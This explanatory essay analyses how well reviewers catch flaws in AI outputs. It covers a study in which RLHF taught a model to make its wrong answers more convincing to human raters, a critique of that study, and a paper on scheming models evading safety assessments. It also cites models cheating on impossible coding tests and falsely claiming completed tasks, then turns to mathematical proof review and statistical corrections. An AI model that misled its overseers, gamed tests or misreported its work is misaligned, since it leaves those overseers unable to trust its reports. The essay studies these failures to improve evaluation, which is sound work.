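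After training, raters approved of more outputs, by 6 and 9 percentage points for the two versions of the reading task and 14 points for programming. Correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted many more of the wrong outputs:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training | Rise |
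|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judged arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

Wen and colleagues describe the rises as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these figures are percentage points. Both rates rose by about 60% relative to where they started. Wen and colleagues also call these acceptances false positives, but here they are misses because the signal to detect is the flaw.

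### Which changed, sensitivity or criterion?

The study does not report how often raters rejected correct outputs, but other figures allow an estimate. Let a be the share of outputs that are correct and E the share of all verdicts that are wrong. Wrong verdicts are either misses or false alarms, so

E = (1 − a)(1 − H) + aF

Rearranging this gives F. Raters misjudged 31.3% of programs before training, so if 35% of the programs were correct, F was about (0.313 − 0.65 × 0.296)/0.35, or 34%. The estimates below assume that 35% of programs and half of the reading answers were correct both before and after training. These shares are close to what a later critique of the study indicates.

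| Task and reward | Training | H | F (estimated) | d′ | c | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judged arguments | Before | 59% | 45% | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.74 |
| Reading, judged arguments | After | 35% | 52% | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.35 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | Before | 53% | 35% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | After | 30% | 26% | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
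| Programming, two easiest tests | Before | 70% | 34% | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.45 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | After | 52% | 42% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.82 |

The false-alarm rates could be off by several points, because the reported misses cover only questions that the model got wrong both times. The fall in d′ is more certain, since it comes mainly from the overall rise in wrong verdicts.

Sensitivity (d′) fell in all three cases, and the criterion (c) rose. The likeliest explanation is that the outputs changed and the raters' cut-off did not. Raters didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training, so they could not have held the two to different standards. The rise in c need not mean that they became more reluctant to reject. If wrong outputs become less suspicious and the cut-off stays the same, the midpoint from which c is measured moves, and c rises by half the fall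 in d′. With the Chatbot Arena reward, c rose by more than half the fall in d′ and false alarms seem to have fallen, perhaps because training made correct answers more convincing too.

After the model was trained with the reward model that had learned from judged arguments, raters misjudged its answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. As with the AI-generated faces that people took for real, a rater's approval was evidence that the answer was wrong. The sample was only 250 questions, so the true d′ may be closer to zero.

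Raters tried at least as hard after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the task and reward, so the result was not caused by a few gullible people.

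Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness. The models' outputs were then correct more often, and raters accepted only slightly more wrong outputs than before. This suggests that rewarding approval, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the mistakes more convincing.

### How the mistakes got past raters

Before training, the model often undermined its own wrong answers in the reading task. It might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other, or invent irrelevant evidence. After training, it argued more consistently and invented evidence that raters found more persuasive, including quotations with statistics.

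The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, while the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one example, the rater accepted the trained model's program, which passed 26.8% of the official tests, and rejected the earlier model's, which passed 58.3%. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more complicated control flow and fewer helper functions, so raters relied more on their own tests. They contained fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

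These results fit the arithmetic of hidden flaws. The raters had a blind spot for programs that work on simple inputs but fail on complicated ones, and the reward favoured those programs. In this task, however, the researchers had built the blind spot into the reward themselves after watching how raters worked.

An automatic detector that uses a model's internal activity had an AUC of 99.3% at spotting bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. The detector did little better than chance on the incorrect programs in this study. Like planted errors, deliberately trained misbehaviour may be easier to find than misbehaviour that arises by accident.

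### A dispute about the training

Wen and colleagues present their result as an unintended effect of a standard RLHF procedure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and concluded that the procedure was far from standard. They found two serious problems with the reading task.

The first is that the training code cut the language model's input to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the length of an average story. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. Without that information, a model can only learn to guess and then argue well for its guess. When they reran the original code, the trained model settled on one letter, either A or B, and gave it about 98%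 of the time.

The reward model had even less information, because it was given the question, the two options and the argument but no part of the story. It could reward an argument for sounding plausible, but it could not check the argument against the story or distinguish an invented quotation from a real one.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the training for the version with Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both models the full story and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and told the reward model to judge whether the argument was correct. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

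They also tried a run that kept the new model and instructions but left the text out again, as the original code had. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story made a large difference. But the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, which conflicts with their statement that the missing text entirely explains the original pattern. The newer model or the new instructions must have contributed to the change. Their test also counts only a fall in accuracy as a failure, whereas the original worry was that approval would rise without a gain in accuracy. A run that stays near chance could still have that problem.

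In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. They did not rerun this task, but would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of its effect. They also did not rerun the reading task with the reward model trained on judged arguments.

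Most importantly, they did not repeat the human study. Their corrected model was right more often, but about 28% of its answers were still wrong, and nobody has measured how many of those a rater would accept. Training can raise accuracy while making the remaining mistakes more convincing. Finding out whether that happened here would require measuring H and F again.

### What the critique leaves standing

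In a reply published with one version of the critique, the original researchers say that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They withheld the story to simulate supervisors who have too little time to check a long text. They add that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have to do the same. They stand by the word "unintended" because they never instructed the models to deceive, trained them on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it, but they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

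The reply is reasonable about the reward model, since real raters often approve of claims they have not checked. But withholding the entire story goes too far, because a rater with three minutes can at least look up a quotation. The reply is weaker on the language model's shortened input, because a rater's lack of time does not prevent the model from reading the text it is answering questions about. The paper mentions neither choice, although both affect whether the procedure was standard.

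The measurements of human raters do not depend on how this dispute is settled. Raters had the passage, knew that the answer might be wrong and earned twice as much for a correct verdict, yet they accepted far more wrong answers after the model was trained. This shows that a model can get better at getting mistakes past people when its reward depends on plausibility, but not how often ordinary RLHF does this. The effect is probably smaller when the model can get the same reward by being right. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

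The models in both studies are also old and, at 7 or 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. A more capable model would make fewer mistakes, but it might also be better at hiding them.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Many plans for overseeing capable AI assume that checking work is easier than producing it, just as checking a password is easier than guessing it. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that this intuition comes from looking only at problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops running. This is easy to do, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it will stop.

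Critics reply that an overseer does not have to judge every possible program. If it isn't clear that a program will stop, the overseer can send it back and ask for one that clearly will. Wentworth answers that this fails if the producer is in effect searching for programs that fool the overseer.

Going by the arithmetic above, each side seems to be right about a different situation. Sending work back helps if the producer just tries again, as in the example, where it cut the share of flawed outputs from 20% to 12%. But if the producer learns from each rejection, as a model does in RLHF, the share may stay at 20% while the flaws become harder to see.

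The two sides also disagree about how many flaws an overseer has to catch. Wentworth says software is secure only if no input can break it, so a checker has to rule out every attack. He thinks reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to find every problem. The critics respond that nobody could write papers either if a single error were fatal. They say delegating work requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

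They add that a flaw can be very hard to find but easy to confirm once somebody points it out, so AI could do much of the searching. They cite entries in a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, which laypeople can recognise fairly quickly once they know where to look. Wentworth answers that people would seldom know about any flaws that were too hard to recognise even with an explanation, so the lack of examples proves little. He notes that juries often fail to recognise a bad argument even after a lawyer has explained what is wrong with it. The critics think experiments can make progress on this where ground truth exists, for instance by measuring whether people need one hour, ten or a hundred to notice a flaw.

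Another reply is that checking work can be hard and still be easier than producing it. A refrigerator may have faults that its owner will never discover, but that is an argument against buying refrigerators only if the owner could build a better one more easily than they could notice the faults. By this standard, delegating work to an AI can make sense even if many flaws go unnoticed.

This is a good defence of delegating work, but it doesn't make a pass stronger evidence. The owner has the best refrigerator they could get and still doesn't know whether it is faulty. That is enough for many purposes, but not when the decision depends on whether something is safe in absolute terms and doing without it is an option, as when a developer decides whether to release a powerful AI system.

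### When the output is a safety assessment

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (2026), considers a decision of that kind. It examines a plan in which AI agents take over more and more of the research on making AI systems safe. Each generation of agents helps assess whether the next is secretly pursuing its own goals, and people rely on that assessment when they decide whether to deploy the new agents. The paper argues that the assessments could be convincing and badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage them.

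The argument concerns tasks with no clear standard of success, where human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much more capable one. If agents learn such tasks from human feedback, they learn to produce research that looks right to people. The remaining mistakes will then mostly be those that reviewers are least likely to catch, as in the example of visible and hidden flaws.

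They expect other features of AI research to make its mistakes harder to catch too:

- Agents may make mistakes that no human researcher would, so reviewers don't think to look for them. An agent might save a test for scheming under a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.
- Agents can produce research much faster than people can read it, which puts pressure on reviewers to hurry.
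- Some arguments may use concepts that people cannot follow.
- Agents that share training data and internal parameters may make the same mistakes, so their results are not independent.

Shared mistakes can matter a lot when reviewers combine many studies. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues its own objective. Ten studies test for this, and each misses scheming half the time but never raises a false alarm. If the studies are independent and all ten find nothing, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and would find nothing even if the model were scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 2.5%, or 100 times higher, although the studies' findings are the same in both cases.

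In most fields, later work exposes errors that reviewers missed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research on very capable AI cannot rely on this, because people might discover an error only after developers have deployed a dangerous system.

This argument is not based on an experiment, and there is limited evidence that AI mistakes already gather in reviewers' blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed a task in 29% of samples. But testers caught these failures, and the paper accepts that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. Human researchers also write to satisfy reviewers, so the argument depends on AI research being more strongly optimised for approval than human research is. That is plausible for agents trained on human feedback, but nobody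 has measured it.

Developers can avoid the problem when they can reward correctness directly, as in the programming experiment, when the reward used all the official tests. For research that nobody can score this way, Bowkis and colleagues see two main options. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that are easier to check and hope that the skill carries over, but they would struggle to confirm that it had. Or they could split a hard judgment into smaller ones, though some of those would still be hard, and someone would have to combine them without treating related evidence as independent. Bowkis and colleagues suggest comparing such methods in experiments similar to sandwiching, with experts' verdicts as ground truth.

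## Expert review of AI-written mathematical proofs

Mathematics has a clear standard of success, which much safety research lacks. A proof must show that a statement follows from accepted assumptions and earlier theorems, so any invalid step is a flaw, however convincing the rest is. If specialists check a proof closely and find no invalid step, that can be strong evidence that there is none. The strength of this evidence depends on who checked the proof, how long they spent, and whether a computer also checked the steps.

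### Ten problems from unpublished research

In February 2026, 11 mathematicians released ten problems that had come up in their own work. *First Proof* (2026) explains that the questions had never been public and that the answers stayed encrypted for a short time. Each problem was a lemma, a minor theorem that helps prove a larger one. AI companies and the public had about a week to try them.

According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the organisers also ran their own tests, in which AI models produced confident proofs of all ten problems. Only the proofs of problems 9 and 10 were correct, and a nearly identical proof of problem 9 already existed.

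OpenAI ran an unreleased model, with some human guidance, and posted ten proof attempts on 14 February. Its chief scientist said that six had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lowered the number to five. OpenAI had first thought its proof of problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

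Wrong proofs written by AI are hard to recognise. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes models that cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten problems, but that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet. First Proof's pilot had no formal grading, only an online message board.

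### Thirty referees and two days

For the second round, in June 2026, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and hired referees. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe how four systems each had 24 hours to solve ten new problems without human help. Thirty specialists then met at Harvard for two days to judge 39 proofs, without knowing which system had written which. Two or three referees read each proof, and the editors combined their reports into one verdict:

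| Verdict | Meaning | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only stylistic objections | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few problems that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that would take significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | No clearly salvageable strategy | 19 |

Of the 39 proofs, 17 passed, meaning they received one of the first two verdicts. The editors told referees to classify the revisions for an error or gap as minor if they were so confident a competent mathematician could fix it that nobody would need to review the fix. Otherwise, the revisions were major. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated below "minor revisions", however bad its citations were.

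The best system, ProofCouncil, passed on six problems. It submitted nothing on another because of errors in OpenAI's service, and Abouzaid and colleagues think it would plausibly have passed that one too. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* also gives a score of six or seven, but attributes the uncertainty to borderline verdicts. In the published report, though, the closest calls were between major revisions and rejection, which would not change the score. On problem 8, for example, referees debated how to treat a ProofCouncil proof that relied on a "fact" supposedly in the literature. The fact was not there, but the referees thought it was probably true and spent a long time trying to prove it.

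The third round followed in October 2026, with another ten problems and thirty reviewers. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the threshold for a correct answer, which was 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and these results:

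| System | Main AI model | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Wrong answers could now score below zero, which gave systems a reason to submit nothing when they had no sound proof. Siege withheld five answers and submitted five, three of which were correct. First Proof (2026) reports that every Humanize submission contained major errors, but that each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system.

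### Why a pass from these referees counts for more

The referees in the second round failed more than half of the proofs, so they were willing to object. They also gave reasons that other people could check. One proof relied on a lemma that the referees disproved with a counterexample. Another contained two inequalities that could not hold, because doubling the size of the shapes multiplied one side by 16 and the other by 32. A third quoted a theorem that was not in the paper it cited. A valid counterexample settles whether a lemma is false, whereas two teachers may disagree indefinitely about the pacing of a lesson.

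Specialists also know where a proof is likely to fail. The AI systems tended to write out routine steps in great detail and hurry over the hardest ones, sometimes remarking that "standard arguments" were enough. On problem 5, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro identified the key difficulty and cited a theorem to deal with it, but the theorem holds only "almost everywhere" and the proof requires it to hold everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would have found this error hard to isolate, but all three referees recommended rejection.

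Some referees had personal reasons to read closely. Several proofs of problem 2 followed a paper by Richard Schwartz, in places line by line, and two of them did not cite it. One referee, apparently Schwartz himself, called it shocking that a list of references omitted "mine".

How much confidence a pass justifies depends on the share of fatal flaws that referees catch. Suppose half of all submitted proofs have a fatal flaw, sound proofs always pass, and three referees review each proof independently. If each referee catches 80% of fatal flaws, a proof that all three pass has less than a 1% chance of being fatally flawed. If each catches only 25%, roughly the share of planted errors that medical reviewers caught in papers, the chance is about 30%.

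Nobody has measured what share of flaws the First Proof referees caught, but their agreement suggests that each referee was likely to catch the flaws that any of them found. The editors' summaries mention no referee who would have passed a proof that failed. If each referee had independently caught half of the fatal flaws, three referees would have agreed on only one in seven of the flawed proofs that any of them caught. This evidence is limited because several of the failed submissions included an admission that they were incomplete, which made them easy to reject, and because agreement can't reveal a flaw that every referee missed.

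Reviewers may be less reliable when their own organisation produced the proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system for checking proofs, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems in mathematics. Outside experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed.

However, the main conclusions of all eleven preprints still held after revision. Passing review is therefore stronger evidence that a theorem is true and its proof repairable than that every line of the proof is right. First Proof's "minor revisions" category reflects the same distinction.

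Extra reviews by similar AI systems may add little. In another case from the *Notes*, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a 2022 conjecture and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error, which GPT-6 Pro repaired. Three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no errors, but OSVerify found another one that invalidated the proof. These cases were selected, so they don't show how often OSVerify is right.

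### Time under scrutiny

A proof that nobody has refuted after one day has faced much less of a test than one that has stood for months. Let u be the share of fatal flaws that readers would never find, and let τ be the average time they take to find the others. If they find those at a steady rate and never reject a sound proof, the likelihood ratio of "no fatal flaw found after time t" is

u + (1 − u) × e^(−t/τ)

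With τ = 30 days and a 50% chance of a fatal flaw at the start, the chance falls like this:

| Time without a refutation | Chance of a fatal flaw if readers would eventually find them all | Chance if they would never find one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 49% | 49% |
| 7 days | 44% | 45% |
| 30 days | 27% | 30% |
| 180 days | 0.2% | 9% |

The first day of review hardly changes anything. After six months, almost all the remaining doubt comes from flaws that these readers cannot find, so giving the same readers more time would barely help.

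Time here means the time competent people spend looking for errors. A paper that nobody reads can go unrefuted for years and be no better tested than on its first day, while a concentrated review can achieve a lot quickly. In First Proof's second round, each referee read about three or four proofs in two days, or half a day or more per proof. A typical mathematical proof spends half a year or longer in review, though the referee works on it for only part of that time.

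Early reactions to AI proofs can change within days. OpenAI changed its mind about problem 2 in less than a week. On 6 October 2026, it released hundreds of papers on open problems across mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 problems, some solved only in special cases. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in research at this level.

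More than a month after the release, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, still put the number of retracted papers at three. That is reassuring, especially for the results that attracted the most attention, but it is weaker evidence about the less prominent papers, because few specialists are available to check hundreds of papers released on one day.

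OpenAI also selected which results to release. It had given its model about 4,000 problems and published results on fewer than a tenth of them. If the model had produced a wrong proof good enough to pass internal review on 1% of the other problems, about 36 wrong proofs would have been published alongside the sound ones. Outside readers are valuable because they had no part in choosing what to publish, and computer checking can remove the problem altogether.

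### What a proof checker leaves for people to check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check each step. The author, human or AI, writes a formal statement of the theorem and then a formal proof. If any step does not follow, Lean rejects the proof almost without fail. Lean had a bug in 2026 that undermined this guarantee, but such bugs are rare and far less of a concern than a tired referee missing an error.

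In signal detection terms, Lean has an extremely low criterion for reporting a flaw. It rejects any proof with a gap, including the many sound proofs in journals that leave obvious steps to the reader. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that the idea behind the proof is wrong, but a pass is very strong evidence that the proof is valid. Suppose Lean accepted one in a million invalid proofs and only one in a hundred proofs that mathematicians would consider sound. The likelihood ratio of a pass (invalid to sound) would still be 0.0001.

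Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to check that this statement matches what the mathematician meant. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses its "natural numbers" type, which includes zero. The formal statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

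If a theorem is mistakenly formalized as a false statement, someone would soon notice, since nobody could prove it. A formal statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it may have a valid proof that Lean will accept but that establishes less than the theorem in the paper.

Comparing the two statements is usually easier than checking a whole proof, but the amount of work varies widely. The Fermat example takes two lines. A recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard library. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena reports meeting nobody who had carefully checked the definitions for the 26 exceptional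 groups.

Xena considers the proof's existence the best evidence that this statement is right. This reasoning works for many possible mistakes. If a definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it. But if a definition let in too much, the theorem would be weaker and the proof would still be valid.

People also have to run the checker on the actual code. Anthropic asked the mathematician who writes Xena to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An ordinary computer ran out of memory checking it, so the mathematician declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code passed.

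"Checked in Lean" can also mean that only part of a paper was checked. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. The Lean check is conclusive for the corollary, but confidence in the full result has to come from people reading the paper. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the published proof about the equations of fluid flow, which also came with Lean code, covered less than OpenAI's announcement had suggested.

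### The Yang–Mills committee

In autumn 2026, OpenAI proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the forces between elementary particles, but nobody had shown that the quantum version is mathematically rigorous in four dimensions. OpenAI gave its proof to a panel of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, before publishing it.

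In a statement of 3 November in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said that the committee was checking whether the formal definitions and statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean version agreed with the written argument. The committee did not spend its time looking for invalid steps. Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer determines whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The committee had finished checking the first submission by 25 November.

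OpenAI's formal statement of its result was slightly too weak to show that it had constructed Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. This is much better evidence than if the experts had read the original statement and raised no objection, because they found a specific way the result could have fallen short and ruled it out.

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. Lean can't detect this, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the idea. Missing credit was common in First Proof too. In the third round, reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, although seven of the solutions were correct.

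Some people objected that the committee had kept the proof private while reviewing it. A short delay lets experts publish an account of what a proof establishes along with the proof, but it also prevents everyone else from looking for errors. Douglas and colleagues suspended the delays until physicists had discussed the policy openly. They published the rest of OpenAI's material immediately, listed the problems they knew about, and marked each item "unassessed" so that readers would not take the lack of further objections as approval.

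## How to find out why raters saw no flaw

Most evaluators have no proof checker to tell them which outputs are sound. But if raters pass nearly everything, the four possible explanations predict different results when the evaluator changes one part of the review:

| Test | Few flaws | Low sensitivity | High criterion | Selection for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix in outputs with known flaws | Raters catch most of them | Raters miss most of them | Raters miss most of them | Raters catch ordinary flaws but miss those in selected outputs |
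| Ask how suspicious each output seems | Known flaws score much higher than sound outputs | Known flaws score about the same as sound outputs | Known flaws score much higher, but raters don't flag them | Flaws in selected outputs score lower than ordinary flaws |
| Reward raters more for catching flaws | Extra flags are mostly wrong | Hits and false alarms rise about equally | Hits rise much more than false alarms | Extra flags catch few of the remaining flaws |
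| Allow more time or use experts | They still find almost nothing | They may find flaws that the first raters missed | More time changes little | They may find flaws, mostly of kinds the first raters miss |
| Use outputs that nobody selected | Hit rate stays about the same | Hit rate stays about the same | Hit rate stays about the same | Hit rate is higher |

Raters may see no flaw for several reasons at once. Tests with known flaws, such as planted errors, come first because most of the other tests depend on them.

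Graded ratings help when raters flag nothing. Suppose two groups each review 100 flawed and 100 sound outputs and pass them all, but also record how much doubt they felt:

| Group | Outputs | No doubt | Slight doubt | Strong doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Flawed | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| A | Sound | 60 | 28 | 12 |
| B | Flawed | 50 | 32 | 18 |
| B | Sound | 52 | 30 | 18 |

If strong doubt counts as a flag, group A has H = 50% and F = 12%. If any doubt counts, the rates are 80% and 40%. Both pairs give a d′ of 1.1 to 1.2, and the area under an ROC curve drawn through them is about 0.75. Group B's area is about 0.51, barely above chance. Group A noticed many of the flaws and needs encouragement to report them, while group B needs better tools or different raters.

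Raters who are afraid to criticise may also hide their doubts when rating outputs on a scale, but a forced choice between a flawed and a sound output avoids this problem.

Changing the payoffs tests the criterion more directly. If group A started flagging everything it strongly doubted, its hit rate would rise by 50 points and its false-alarm rate by only 12. In group B, both rates would rise equally. Telling raters that flaws are common should have a similar effect, but either change may also make them look harder, which would raise their sensitivity. Giving raters a fixed time for each output reduces this problem.

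Reviews by experts or by raters with extra time also need planted errors, to test whether these reviewers catch flaws. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study spent about 20 minutes researching each answer and still grew more confident in wrong ones. If experts find no flaw, the same four explanations apply.

To test for selection, the evaluator can compare raters' hit rates on flawed outputs from before and after a model's training on approval. The ground truth has to come from a source not used in the training, such as a full set of program tests. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the hit rate fell from 70% before training to 52% after.

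### Correcting the flag rate

An evaluator who knows H and F can estimate the true flaw rate from the share of outputs that raters flag. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Rogan and Gladen published a standard solution in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies that solution to AI models that grade other models' answers.

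Let π be the share of outputs that are flawed and q the share that raters flag. Flags are either hits or false alarms, so

q = πH + (1 − π)F

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

π = (q − F)/(H − F)

The EduPanel experts had H = 0.44 and F = 0.10. If they flagged 15% of outputs, the estimate would be 0.05/0.34, or about 15%. The estimate matches the share flagged only because misses and false alarms cancel out at that rate. If they flagged 25%, the estimate would be 44%.

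With H = 0.12, a flag rate of 15% gives an estimated flaw rate of 250%, which is impossible. Raters with these rates should flag between 10% and 12% of outputs, however many are flawed, so 15% means that the measured H or F is wrong for these outputs or that chance distorted the sample. When H equals F, raters flag the same share of outputs whatever the flaw rate is, and the formula divides by zero.

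Even a plausible estimate can be very imprecise. Suppose raters flag 15% of 300 outputs, and the evaluator measured H = 0.44 and F = 0.10 on 100 flawed and 100 sound outputs. Lee and colleagues' method then gives a 95% confidence interval for the flaw rate of 0% to about 34%. With ten times as many outputs in all three sets, the interval would be about 9% to 21%. More than half of the uncertainty here comes from F, so testing raters on more sound outputs would help more than planting more errors.

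The correction still works when the test batch has more flaws than the real outputs, as long as H and F are the same in both. That assumption may be reasonable for an AI judge that reads one output at a time. But people miss a larger share of flaws when flaws are rare, so measuring H on a batch with many flaws will usually make the estimated flaw rate too low.

Researchers also have to assume that error rates stay the same on new kinds of cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to an AI judge's decisions about whether pairs of review comments were similar. The researchers had not tested the judge on pairs in which people wrote both comments. They assumed its error rates would be the same on those pairs, which they call plausible but untested.

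### What a clean record rules out

If raters flag none of n outputs, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero or negative, but the record still limits how common flaws can be. The chance that raters flag any one output is at least πH. The chance that they flag none of n is therefore at most

(1 − πH)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nπH)

This is below 5% when nπH is more than about 3. So, with 95% confidence,

π < 3/(nH)

| H | Highest plausible flaw rate after 300 passes | Passes needed to show a flaw rate below 1% |
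|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 300 |
| 0.44 | 2.3% | About 680 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 6,000 |

Above all, this bound assumes that the evaluator measured H on flaws like the real ones. If raters can never see a certain kind of flaw, H is zero for that kind, and the evaluator can't conclude from any number of passes that it is rare. The outputs must also be a random sample of those the evaluator cares about, and largely independent of one another. If 300 reports share a template with an error in it, raters who overlook the error in one report will probably overlook it in all of them.

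H is an estimate. If raters caught 44 of 100 planted errors, their true hit rate could plausibly be as low as 36%, which would raise the bound from 2.3% to 2.8%.

For the measured H to apply, raters must also behave in ordinary work as they did in the test. A rater who wrongly flagged 10% of sound outputs in the test should flag about 30 of 300 sound outputs in ordinary work. At that rate, the chance of flagging none is less than one in a trillion. If the rater does flag none, this suggests that they have become more reluctant to flag or have stopped reading, so the measured H no longer applies.

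### What more raters add

Adding raters helps a lot if they miss different flaws. Suppose each rater misses half of all flaws. Their misses could be fully independent, or 30% of flaws could be invisible to everyone, with each rater independently missing about 29% of the rest.

| Raters | Flaws that all of them miss, if independent | Flaws that all of them miss, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
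| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 36% |
| 3 | 13% | 32% |
| 5 | 3% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 30% |

Comparing the lists of flaws that raters found doesn't reveal a blind spot they share. Ecologists estimate animal populations by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times, and the same method can estimate how many flaws exist. If two raters each find 50 flaws and 25 are on both lists, the estimate is 50 × 50/25 = 100. But if 30 of 100 flaws are invisible to both raters and each still finds 50, about 36 would be on both lists and the estimate would be only 70. Finding the other 30 requires planted errors or some other ground truth.

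Shared errors are common among AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one item would have fooled all nine. A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine AI judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 provide about as much evidence as 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten other AI judges were worth about 3.5, and that using different model families or prompts did not eliminate the shared errors. These results don't show how strongly human raters' errors overlap, but researchers can measure that in the same way.

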